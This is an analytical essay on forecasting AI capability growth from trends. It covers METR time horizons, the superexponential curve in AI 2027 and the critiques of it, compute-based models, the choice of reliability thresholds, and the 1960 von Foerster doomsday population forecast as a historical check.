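In the worked case, the rule gives an 85% chance that the trend lasts until the working-month date in May 2027, and a 74% chance that it lasts until the working-year date in July 2028. But these figures depend on when the trend is taken to have started. The faster pace that METR found for models since 2024 was about two years old in February 2026, and for a two-year-old trend the chances are 61% and 45%.

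The estimate also depends on whether the trend's age is counted in years or doublings, and the rule doesn't specify which to use. METR's record from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 covers 14.4 doublings. If age is counted in doublings, the trend has a 79% chance of lasting the 3.8 more needed to reach a time horizon of one working month, compared with 85% if age is counted in years.

The rule's forecasts become hard to believe over longer periods. It gives an even chance of seven more years at 122 days per doubling, which would bring the horizon to about 12,000 working years. Few people would accept that forecast based only on the trend's age.

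By 29 March 2020, official case numbers in the Spanish epidemic had been growing for 30 days, and they peaked 20 days later. Lindy's law gave a 40% chance that growth would end within 20 days, so it did no worse than a detailed model that gave a 26% chance of any peak at all. One case proves very little, but it suggests that Lindy's law is a reasonable starting point when the alternative is a curve fitted to early data.

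Alexander's rule estimates the time until a trend changes shape, whether by speeding up or slowing down. It gives no reason to think that growth will slow in any particular year, which is a fair objection to critics who simply assert that it will. But it also gives no reason to expect a constant rate for seven years.

### When each doubling takes less time

Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time shrinks. It can shrink in many ways, and in the version that has attracted the most argument each doubling takes a fixed fraction α less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take

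T × (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^(n−1)) = T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α.

As n increases, (1 − α)^n approaches zero and the total time approaches T/α, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 forecast for world population used a curve with the same property.

Here is the effect with a starting horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10% per doubling:

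| Doublings | Horizon | Months at a constant 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 180 | 44.3 |

The horizon becomes infinite after T/α, which is 45 months. This formula doesn't include the baseline or the threshold, so data about the level of AI can't change the end date. With a constant doubling time, lowering the baseline from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a drop of 36 doublings, would delay every crossing by more than 13 years. Here it doesn't delay the end date at all, as long as T and α stay the same.

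The end date depends heavily on T and α. With a reduction of 10%, the end date is ten current doubling times away. Starting from February 2026, METR's doubling time of 89 days puts the infinite horizon in July 2028, and its doubling time of 207 days puts it in October 2031. Halving α doubles the wait. A forecaster can measure T, with the difficulties already described, but measuring α requires detecting a change in a rate that is itself uncertain.

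### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project used this curve in AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Alexander wrote the story. One of the technical appendices supporting it forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply.

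The simpler of the appendix's two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set the threshold at ten years of work, and another at a month and a half. The model gives 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slowing growth. It then shortens all timelines to account for AI speeding up AI research, so even the "exponential" version accelerates.

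The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. titotal points out that the superexponential curve reaches infinity whatever the starting horizon, and credits a Reddit user with running the simulation from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The model also fixed the reduction at 10%, with no uncertainty, while the caption of a published graph gave 15%. With 15%, the curve reaches infinity after 30 months instead of 45.

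titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the past almost equally well. One had the AI 2027 form and reached infinity by 2030. The other, a gentler curve, gave a horizon of a few months for the same year. Castro and colleagues had found the same problem with epidemics, where curves that agree about the past separate quickly.

titotal also criticises the S-curve in AI 2027's second method. The forecasters extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, to 1.5, their estimate for the best human. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and said that changing it made little difference, but they only tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. titotal also found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the fitted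 curve. Lifland answered that the curve had informed those dates.

### The authors' response

In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues defended most of the model but accepted that titotal had found a bug in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up research. Fixing it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Combined with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some changes by Lifland's team, the fix moved the median in the simpler method, with Lifland's parameters, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

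AI Futures Project now thinks the original weight of 45% on the superexponential curve was too low, for two reasons. First, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, long tasks rely on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. An AI that has these skills for a month-long task can apply many of them to a year-long one, so later doublings should be easier.

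The first argument holds if its premises do, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Horizons could keep doubling at a constant pace up to ten working years and only then grow much faster, which would not affect a forecast for one working month. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration starts at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He estimated how much easier the later doublings would be before working out what this implied for the curve. The result was that each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% less between weeks and years. The team's newer model uses a median of 8% throughout.

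They respond to the nanosecond example by tying the doubling time to a level of capability, so a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, adding 36 doublings at the start would make the first one last about 16 years. The baseline then affects the date again, and the example is no longer absurd. But the end date still depends on how fast doublings get easier, and they agree that METR's data provide little evidence about this, so the date is only as credible as their reasoning about skills.

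### What drives the trend

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) argues that the horizon trend depends on exponential growth in inputs such as computing power, staff and data. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train models doubles every six months. Five more years at that pace would require about a thousand times as much computing power, so each further doubling is harder to pay for.

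Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this dependence into a forecast. Their argument has four steps.

1. A model's horizon depends on its effective compute, A × C, where C is the computing power used in training and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use it.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. The yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the computing power used for experiments, λ measures how much more experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find.
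3. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Faster progress than that would use up the easy ideas, and slower progress would leave more of them for the growing number of experiments.
4. If C and E grow at the same rate, so does total computing power, and A × C grows at (1 + λ/β) times that rate. Since horizons and computing power both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, the growth rate of the horizon must be a constant multiple of the growth rate of computing power.

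According to Whitfill and colleagues' theory, if computing power starts growing half as fast, the horizon's doubling time doubles. They tested part of this theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the amount of training differs. Horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. They consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

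One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Distant thresholds are delayed most because more of the growth towards them takes place after the slowdown.

Those dates assume the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025. At the recent four-month pace, the horizon would reach a working month in 2027, before the slowdown begins, so by the same reasoning the slowdown would not delay that date. In the worked case, the slowdown is therefore mainly a risk to the date for the workyear threshold.

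If the theory explains the recent acceleration, in which the doubling time fell from 207 days to 122, computing power should also have grown about 1.7 times as fast. The evidence conflicts. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI figure that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a single steady rate. Todd finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, which helps pay for computing power, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in 2026. Measured in doublings per year, that is a 1.8-fold acceleration. But revenue is a poor substitute for computing power, and better models also bring in more revenue, so the similar figures don't show which caused which.

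Part of the acceleration in revenue may come from adding companies together. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies with revenues of 9 and 1 grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. The total grows superexponentially, but never faster than tenfold a year, so it does not reach infinity at any finite date.

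METR's study of Anthropic raises the same question about inputs. METR attributes the company's faster pace mainly to its use of AI in research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics point instead to spending on computing power, which they say is growing even faster than the capabilities of Anthropic's models. If spending is responsible, the faster pace will last as long as investors and customers keep paying for it, whereas if AI research by AI is responsible, the pace could keep rising, provided that the feedback is strong enough.

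### How strong the feedback must be

A simple equation shows what "strong enough" means. Let A stand for AI capability, k for a constant, and let

yearly improvement in A = k × A^(1+ε).

Better AI does more research, which raises the exponent ε, while new ideas become harder to find, which lowers it. If the two effects cancel, ε is zero and growth is exponential. If ε is positive, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the previous one, and A becomes infinite on a finite date. The 10% reduction per doubling in AI 2027 corresponds to an ε of only 0.15. If ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. A small change in either effect can therefore turn slowing growth into growth that becomes infinite on a finite date.

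*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu et al., 2026) models several such feedback loops and finds that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI which is 1% better raises research output by 0.8%, and that each 1% of extra research output makes AI 0.5% better. The product is 0.4. In this simple case, an initial 1% improvement leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7%. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the one before.

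Wu and her co-authors conclude from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger for that. In the simple scheme above, his estimate puts the product between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback adds at most a quarter to improvements from other sources. Neither estimate rules out a self-sustaining acceleration later, since the loop's strength can change, but both count against using the superexponential curve as a default today.

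### Why a cause is better evidence than a good fit

titotal's two curves fitted the same data and gave horizons of a few months and of infinity for 2030. A better fit could not have decided between them, because they disagree only about years for which no data exist. Knowledge of the cause can help, because it comes from outside the curve.

*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examines the Zika outbreak in Brazil. Its estimate of the outbreak's final size from case counts alone settled only after the turning point had passed. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and from May each year Brazil has too few of them to sustain an outbreak, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016, whatever the curve looked like in February. When the researchers fixed the turning point in advance, their estimates converged as data came in, and were better the closer the assumed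 date was to the true one.

Forecasters can learn something about AI's inputs ahead of time, because companies order chips and begin building data centres well before they train models with them. A forecaster who believes that computing power drives the trend can therefore check in 2026 whether companies are acquiring enough of it for a 2028 date. If they aren't, the forecast needs a later date, even if METR's chart still shows a straight line. A forecaster who relies only on the line must wait until the time horizons fall below it, and then wait longer to find out whether the shortfall was noise.

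Causal forecasts also rest on assumptions that may be wrong. The compute forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that experiments, rather than researchers, limit the growth of algorithms, which rules out a runaway acceleration from AI researchers. If that assumption is wrong, the delays they forecast could be wrong too. The assumption can be tested before 2033 by measuring how much faster algorithms improve when a company adds AI researchers without adding computing power. In a July note on the economics of self-improvement, two researchers at METR (2026) say they model the feedback loops for this kind of forecasting, and their paper with Wu lists measurements that AI companies could feasibly publish.

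## Which value of the measure counts as the capability

Even if the growth rate is known and constant, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, the value of the measure to wait for. The fifth premise is that a system that reaches this threshold has the capability. The formula for the crossing date contains the threshold only in the ratio threshold / baseline, so doubling the threshold delays the date exactly as much as halving the baseline.

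Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project used to require a time horizon of three working years for an automated coder, an AI that could take over all of an AI company's programming. He later cut this to one. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at 122 days per doubling. The change moves the date in the worked case from early February 2029 to late July 2028, although neither the models nor their rate of improvement has changed.

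Forecasters who work together can choose thresholds that are much further apart. The two for AI 2027's superhuman coder, one of ten working years and the other of a month and a half, are 6.3 doublings apart, or a little over two years at the same pace.

No system has reached the threshold yet, so researchers can't correct it by measurement, as they can a baseline, and have to argue for it on other grounds.

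Many public warnings don't state a threshold, so people who name the same year may be predicting different events. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo warns of an intelligence explosion and Ajeya Cotra of extreme superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi notes that people often mean different milestones when they discuss "timelines". He separates AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task, and gives the first somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

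### The computing power of a brain

Early forecasters of machine intelligence had no useful test scores to extrapolate, so they used the brain's estimated computing power as their threshold. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that do similar visual processing, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. In 1998 he put the brain at about 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil's figure was 10^16 calculations per second, and *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) uses 10^15. The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, a difference of 6.6 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, that shifts the forecast date by between six and seven years, which is a tolerable error for a forecast made decades ahead.

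The weaker part of the argument is the step from hardware to thinking. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, lists four things that should be enough to build a neural network that can do any mental task a person can do:

1. Enough computing power to run it, about 10^15 operations per second.
2. Enough computing power to train it, about 10^24 operations. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion (10^9) seconds, and 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24.
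3. A learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The human genome limits the size of this algorithm to well under 100 megabytes.
4. As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

In March 2025 Erdil judged that developers already had the first, second and fourth for most tasks, and that the largest training runs had passed 10^24 operations about two years earlier. AI had therefore reached computing power equivalent to the brain's without matching people at everything. Erdil concludes that its algorithms are still worse than the brain's in many areas. Kurzweil had foreseen this difficulty and allowed extra years for software, but he could not work out how many from Moore's law.

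Erdil replaces the single threshold with a range. He assumes that finding good enough algorithms will take more computing in total than developers have already used, which he puts at no more than 10^30 operations. His upper bound is 10^45 operations, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over the 15 powers of ten in between. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of these, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this because his model may be wrong, but then argues that the true chance is well above 10%, since developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

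This shows the uncertainty better than a single number does, but the result depends heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 10^36 instead of 10^45, the same calculation gives 50% before the halving, and nobody knows how much of evolution's computing a more direct search could skip.

### Hanson's question to experts

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, avoided choosing a number by asking AI experts in 2012 how far their field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. He extrapolated their answers and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. An advantage of this method is that someone who knows the field judges the baseline and the threshold on the same scale, with human level at 100%.

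Suppose an expert answers that the field has come 10% of the way in 20 years. If progress is linear, the other 90% will take 180 years. But if the 10% refers to a quantity that doubles every five years, the remaining 3.3 doublings will take less than 17 years. The expert might also mean that the field has completed 4 of the 40 doublings it needs. The other 36 would then take 180 years, so the linear extrapolation would be correct even though growth is exponential. Hanson's question does not distinguish these cases, and it isn't clear that an expert could.

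Erdil objects to extrapolating benchmark scores in a straight line for two reasons. First, scores have repeatedly failed to rise that way. Second, current systems would do very badly on a good test of remote office work or robotics, and a straight line through such scores could put success centuries away, which he finds unreasonable.

He also objects that people judge the remaining distance by the methods of their day. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could perform only tasks that a programmer could write suitable rules for, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do has no entry for programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. An expert working from that table would have had little reason to expect rapid progress in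 any of them.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. METR's software tasks meet that condition, so a forecaster can start from a measured value. The forecaster still has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete, and how reliably, to count as having the capability.

### How often the system has to succeed

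When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, many readers reacted with alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus replied that the 50% level is arbitrary and too low. He argues that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart based on a 50% success rate doesn't address it.

Raising the required success rate is equivalent to raising the threshold. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, or 2.5 doublings. On METR's success curve, the horizon for a success rate p is shorter than the 50% horizon by

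log(p / (1 − p)) / β doublings,

where β is the steepness of the curve. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of 0.56, and that value gives an idea of what higher standards would cost:

| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Delay at 122 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 0 | none |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 2.5 | 10 months |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 5.2 | 21 months |
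| 99% | 30 seconds | 8.1 | 33 months |

The last two rows come from the formula, not from METR. They rely on the far end of a fitted curve, where a few faulty tasks make a large difference. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, no model can succeed 99% of the time at any length.

If Claude Opus 4.6 has the same ratio between its horizons as GPT-5, an 80% horizon of one working month arrives in early March 2028 instead of mid-May 2027. Starting from a reported 80% horizon gives a similar date. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's at four hours in early 2026, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month, or almost 22 months at the same pace. Marcus notes that METR's existing tasks still leave plenty of headroom at 80%. A forecaster who chooses this standard therefore gets a later date but a better-measured baseline.

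The delay stays the same only if both horizons grow at the same rate. A comment quoted in *METR time horizons now 10x year* says the two have historically moved in lockstep.

*Where's my ten minute AGI* explains why human failures are a poor defence of the 50% level against Marcus's objection. It reports that METR's human testers succeeded on about 100% of four-second tasks and about 50% of one-hour tasks. But many testers failed because they lacked the expertise or gave up out of boredom, and the pay scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or move on to more profitable tasks.

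The right success rate depends on what happens to the failures. A reader commenting on Marcus's post wrote that 50% success may be transformative for a researcher who checks every result, but would be a disaster for a company that sends results directly to customers. Delegating saves the researcher time if checking takes less time than the expected saving, which is four hours for an eight-hour task with a 50% chance of success.

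Checking also affects how long a horizon needs to be. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, Todd argues that AI able to do multi-week tasks would be enough for a large economic effect, because people can break multi-year projects into pieces that take a few weeks or months. He expects the productivity of AI research to more than double if every researcher had ten digital engineers who could complete such pieces.

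Suppose a working year consists of 12 one-month pieces and each depends on the one before. If nobody checks the work and failures are independent, an AI that succeeds on 80% of the pieces finishes the year's work 7% of the time. To finish half the time, it needs to succeed on 94% of them. Todd assumes "a little oversight", and an overseer who catches each failure can have the piece redone. Redoing pieces helps less if repeated attempts fail in the same way, as they usually did in METR's data. Splitting up the project lowers the required horizon, but it either raises the required success rate or leaves more work for people.

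### What AI does on the companies' own research

When METR announced the measure in March 2025, its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and called the measure's connection with real-world impact unclear. Outsiders had little data on that connection until September 2026, when OpenAI published month-by-month success rates for the research tasks its staff give to agents. Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI updated its data in November.

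Ramez Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the tools that agents use. He compares both with the 80% horizons that the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict, which are almost nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and about six hours for Google (41 times longer).

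A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and a factor of 41 adds another five or six weeks. If the gap stays at 33, AI will do a working month of OpenAI's own research, at 80% success, when the benchmark horizon reaches about 5,500 hours. Starting instead from a horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026, the same capability is 9.3 doublings away and arrives around November 2029. Naam considers even a four-month doubling time too fast for real work. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

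OpenAI's own summary sounds much more impressive. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents with an 80% horizon of a quarter of an hour can complete nearly half of the tasks that take people about three hours because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and 80% is a demanding standard.

Putting METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month shows the effect. The calculation below treats the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each range):

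| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles every five months, close to the pace in METR's chart, while the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. The curve of success rate against task length has become flatter, so most of the improvement is on long tasks. OpenAI's claim of rapid progress and Naam's claim of slow progress can therefore both be true of the same agents.

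The calculation is rough because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The published percentages are rounded, so the change in the 80% horizon could be anywhere from a drop of about a quarter to slightly more than a doubling, but the 50% horizon would have grown faster in every case. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted his figure and the figures here are not adjusted. The agents' tasks may also have changed as researchers learned what to delegate.

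Differences between kinds of work may explain why the 80% horizon lags. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If agents often fail at even short tasks of some kinds, that holds down the 80% horizon however well they do on long tasks of other kinds.

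An agent can also be very useful well below the 80% standard. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

A threshold stated in words can leave the required success rate unstated. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days, but it doesn't say how often the system must succeed. On the October curve above, agents would succeed on about one in six tasks that take three working days. Well-defined tasks are probably easier than average, so the intern may do better. But without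 a stated success rate, OpenAI and a sceptic could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether OpenAI has reached its goal.

### Two replies to Naam

The first reply is that METR and the companies count human hours differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam himself reports that someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, a 33-fold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, which is 1.7 doublings or seven months.

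This reply defends METR's measurements but weakens many of the forecasts based on them. If a newcomer needs 167 hours for a job that an insider finishes in 17, an AI with a horizon of one working month can replace about two days of the insider's work. A company that wants to replace a month of its own researchers' work would need to set the threshold at 1,670 hours on METR's scale, which makes the forecast date 13 months later.

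The other reply is that careful forecasters already expected a gap between benchmark times and real times. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario overstates the length of real tasks by more than 100 times, but he credits its forecasters with saying that the two might differ considerably. A forecaster can allow for the gap by raising the threshold, and a large enough increase would cover Naam's factors of 33 and 41. But no fixed increase is enough if the gap keeps growing, so the trend in company data matters more than the level in any one month. The public series covers less than a year and only two companies, which may define tasks and success differently.

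### Tasks that need judgement

A longer horizon is a sensible threshold only if the capability consists of harder versions of the tasks in the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. These fields therefore suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

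In METR's update of November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested some work of this kind by including tasks that need judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said researchers need to do much more work to understand why.

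AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more realistic test. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars for computing. They concluded that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, although two papers are a very small sample. A program can score the tasks behind METR's chart, but success in open-ended research is often unclear at first, and researchers have to test hypotheses, backtrack and consider unconventional approaches.

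These results can't go into the formula for a crossing date. If the share of useful evaluations is zero, the ratio of the threshold to the baseline is infinite, and no number of doublings reaches the threshold. A score of zero doesn't show how close a system is to its first success, so a forecaster who took it as a sign that research judgement is very far off would repeat the mistake Erdil describes. METR would need a finer scale, such as how many hours of a researcher's work it takes to make a model's evaluation usable. Nobody will have a growth rate for judgement to extrapolate until several generations of models have scores on a scale like that.

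## How dated forecasts based on growth trends have turned out

Forecasters extended other trends years or decades ago, and many of the dates they named have passed. We can therefore check which of the five premises held in each case.

### World population and 13 November 2026

In November 1960, three electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois published the most precise of these dates. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They got the year from an equation fitted to data, but they chose the day at least partly as a joke, since 13 November was the birthday of Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who led the work.

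The equation starts with a, the yearly growth of the population N per person:

dN/dt = a × N.

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population becomes denser, because fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and this gives an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for people, who can communicate and join forces against hazards. In their model, a larger population grows faster per person:

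a = a0 × N^(1/k).

The solution is

N = K / (t0 − t)^k,

where t0 is the date on which N becomes infinite. They fitted t0, K and k to 24 estimates of world population, dating from the time of Christ to 1958. The typical deviation from the curve was about 7%. The best value of k was 0.990, so close to 1 that the formula nearly reduces to 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The best value of t0 was 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years either way.

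The population in this formula doubles each time half the remaining years pass, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This growth is much more strongly superexponential than in the AI 2027 model, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Here is what the formula gives for the middle of several years:

| Year | Population in the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth in the formula |
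|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion | 29% |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion | 72% |

Al Bayan's *لماذا حدد علماء في 1960 الـ13 من نوفمبر 2026 لنهاية العالم؟* gives the actual figure for 1980, and NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) gives the comparison for 2025. The population was about four years ahead of the formula's schedule in 1980, but about 21 years behind it in 2025, when it was 8.2 billion, a level the formula reaches in 2004.

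### Thirty years ahead of schedule

Demographers attacked the forecast at once. Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). But the forecast did not prove unreliable that quickly. Umpleby's website lists later checks published in Science, including James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

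The historian Alan MacEachern says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that the formula projected population better than most demographers did throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it only around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, the halfway point. The two accounts hardly conflict, because the formula's figure and the actual population were then so close that a small revision to either would change which was ahead.

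World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula implied growth of only about 1.6% that year, so the real population was growing faster than predicted. The formula's growth rate kept rising after that, but actual growth fell, reaching about 0.9% in 2023. This divergence took three decades to show in the totals because the fast growth of the 1960s had put the population ahead of the formula.

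Comparing population with the curve, as the title of the 1987 check suggests it did, would have made the forecast look very accurate long after its central assumption had failed. Comparing growth rates would have shown the failure much earlier. Of the five premises, the measure was sound, since it is a count of people, and the starting level was about right, but the assumed pattern of growth failed almost as soon as the paper was published. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and adds that nobody could have known this at the time.

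### What the margin of 5.5 years covered

Von Foerster and colleagues were confident in their margin of error partly because the estimate seemed to improve with time. They wrote that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, they thought they could predict it to within about ten years.

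These figures measure how precisely the data determine t0, assuming that the equation is correct and that population keeps following it. If t0 is moved to the late end of the margin, in the spring of 2032, and the other constants are unchanged, the equation still gives 27 billion people for mid-2025, more than three times the real number.

A margin of 5.5 years was probably too narrow, even for someone who accepted the general shape of the curve. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette later fitted data up to 2000 with three end dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko (2025) reports in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exponent k came out at 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. He considers all three consistent with a k of 1, given the scatter in the data, so forty more years of data still left a twenty-year range in the date.

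Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, also disputes that one law held for two thousand years. He finds one pattern of growth until about 1700 and a much faster one afterwards, and he attributes the faster growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The later pattern fits the formula well until 2000, with an end date of 2030. Von Foerster's date was close to that, so a better fit to the modern trend would not have made his forecast accurate.

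### Birchenall and others on why the growth ended

In October 2026, Science revisited the forecast in an essay by Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that Birchenall finds nothing wrong with the mathematics and says the formula outperformed conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks von Foerster's mistake was to treat the demography of his own time as permanent. He compares this to an observer in 200 BCE extending the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, who would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000.

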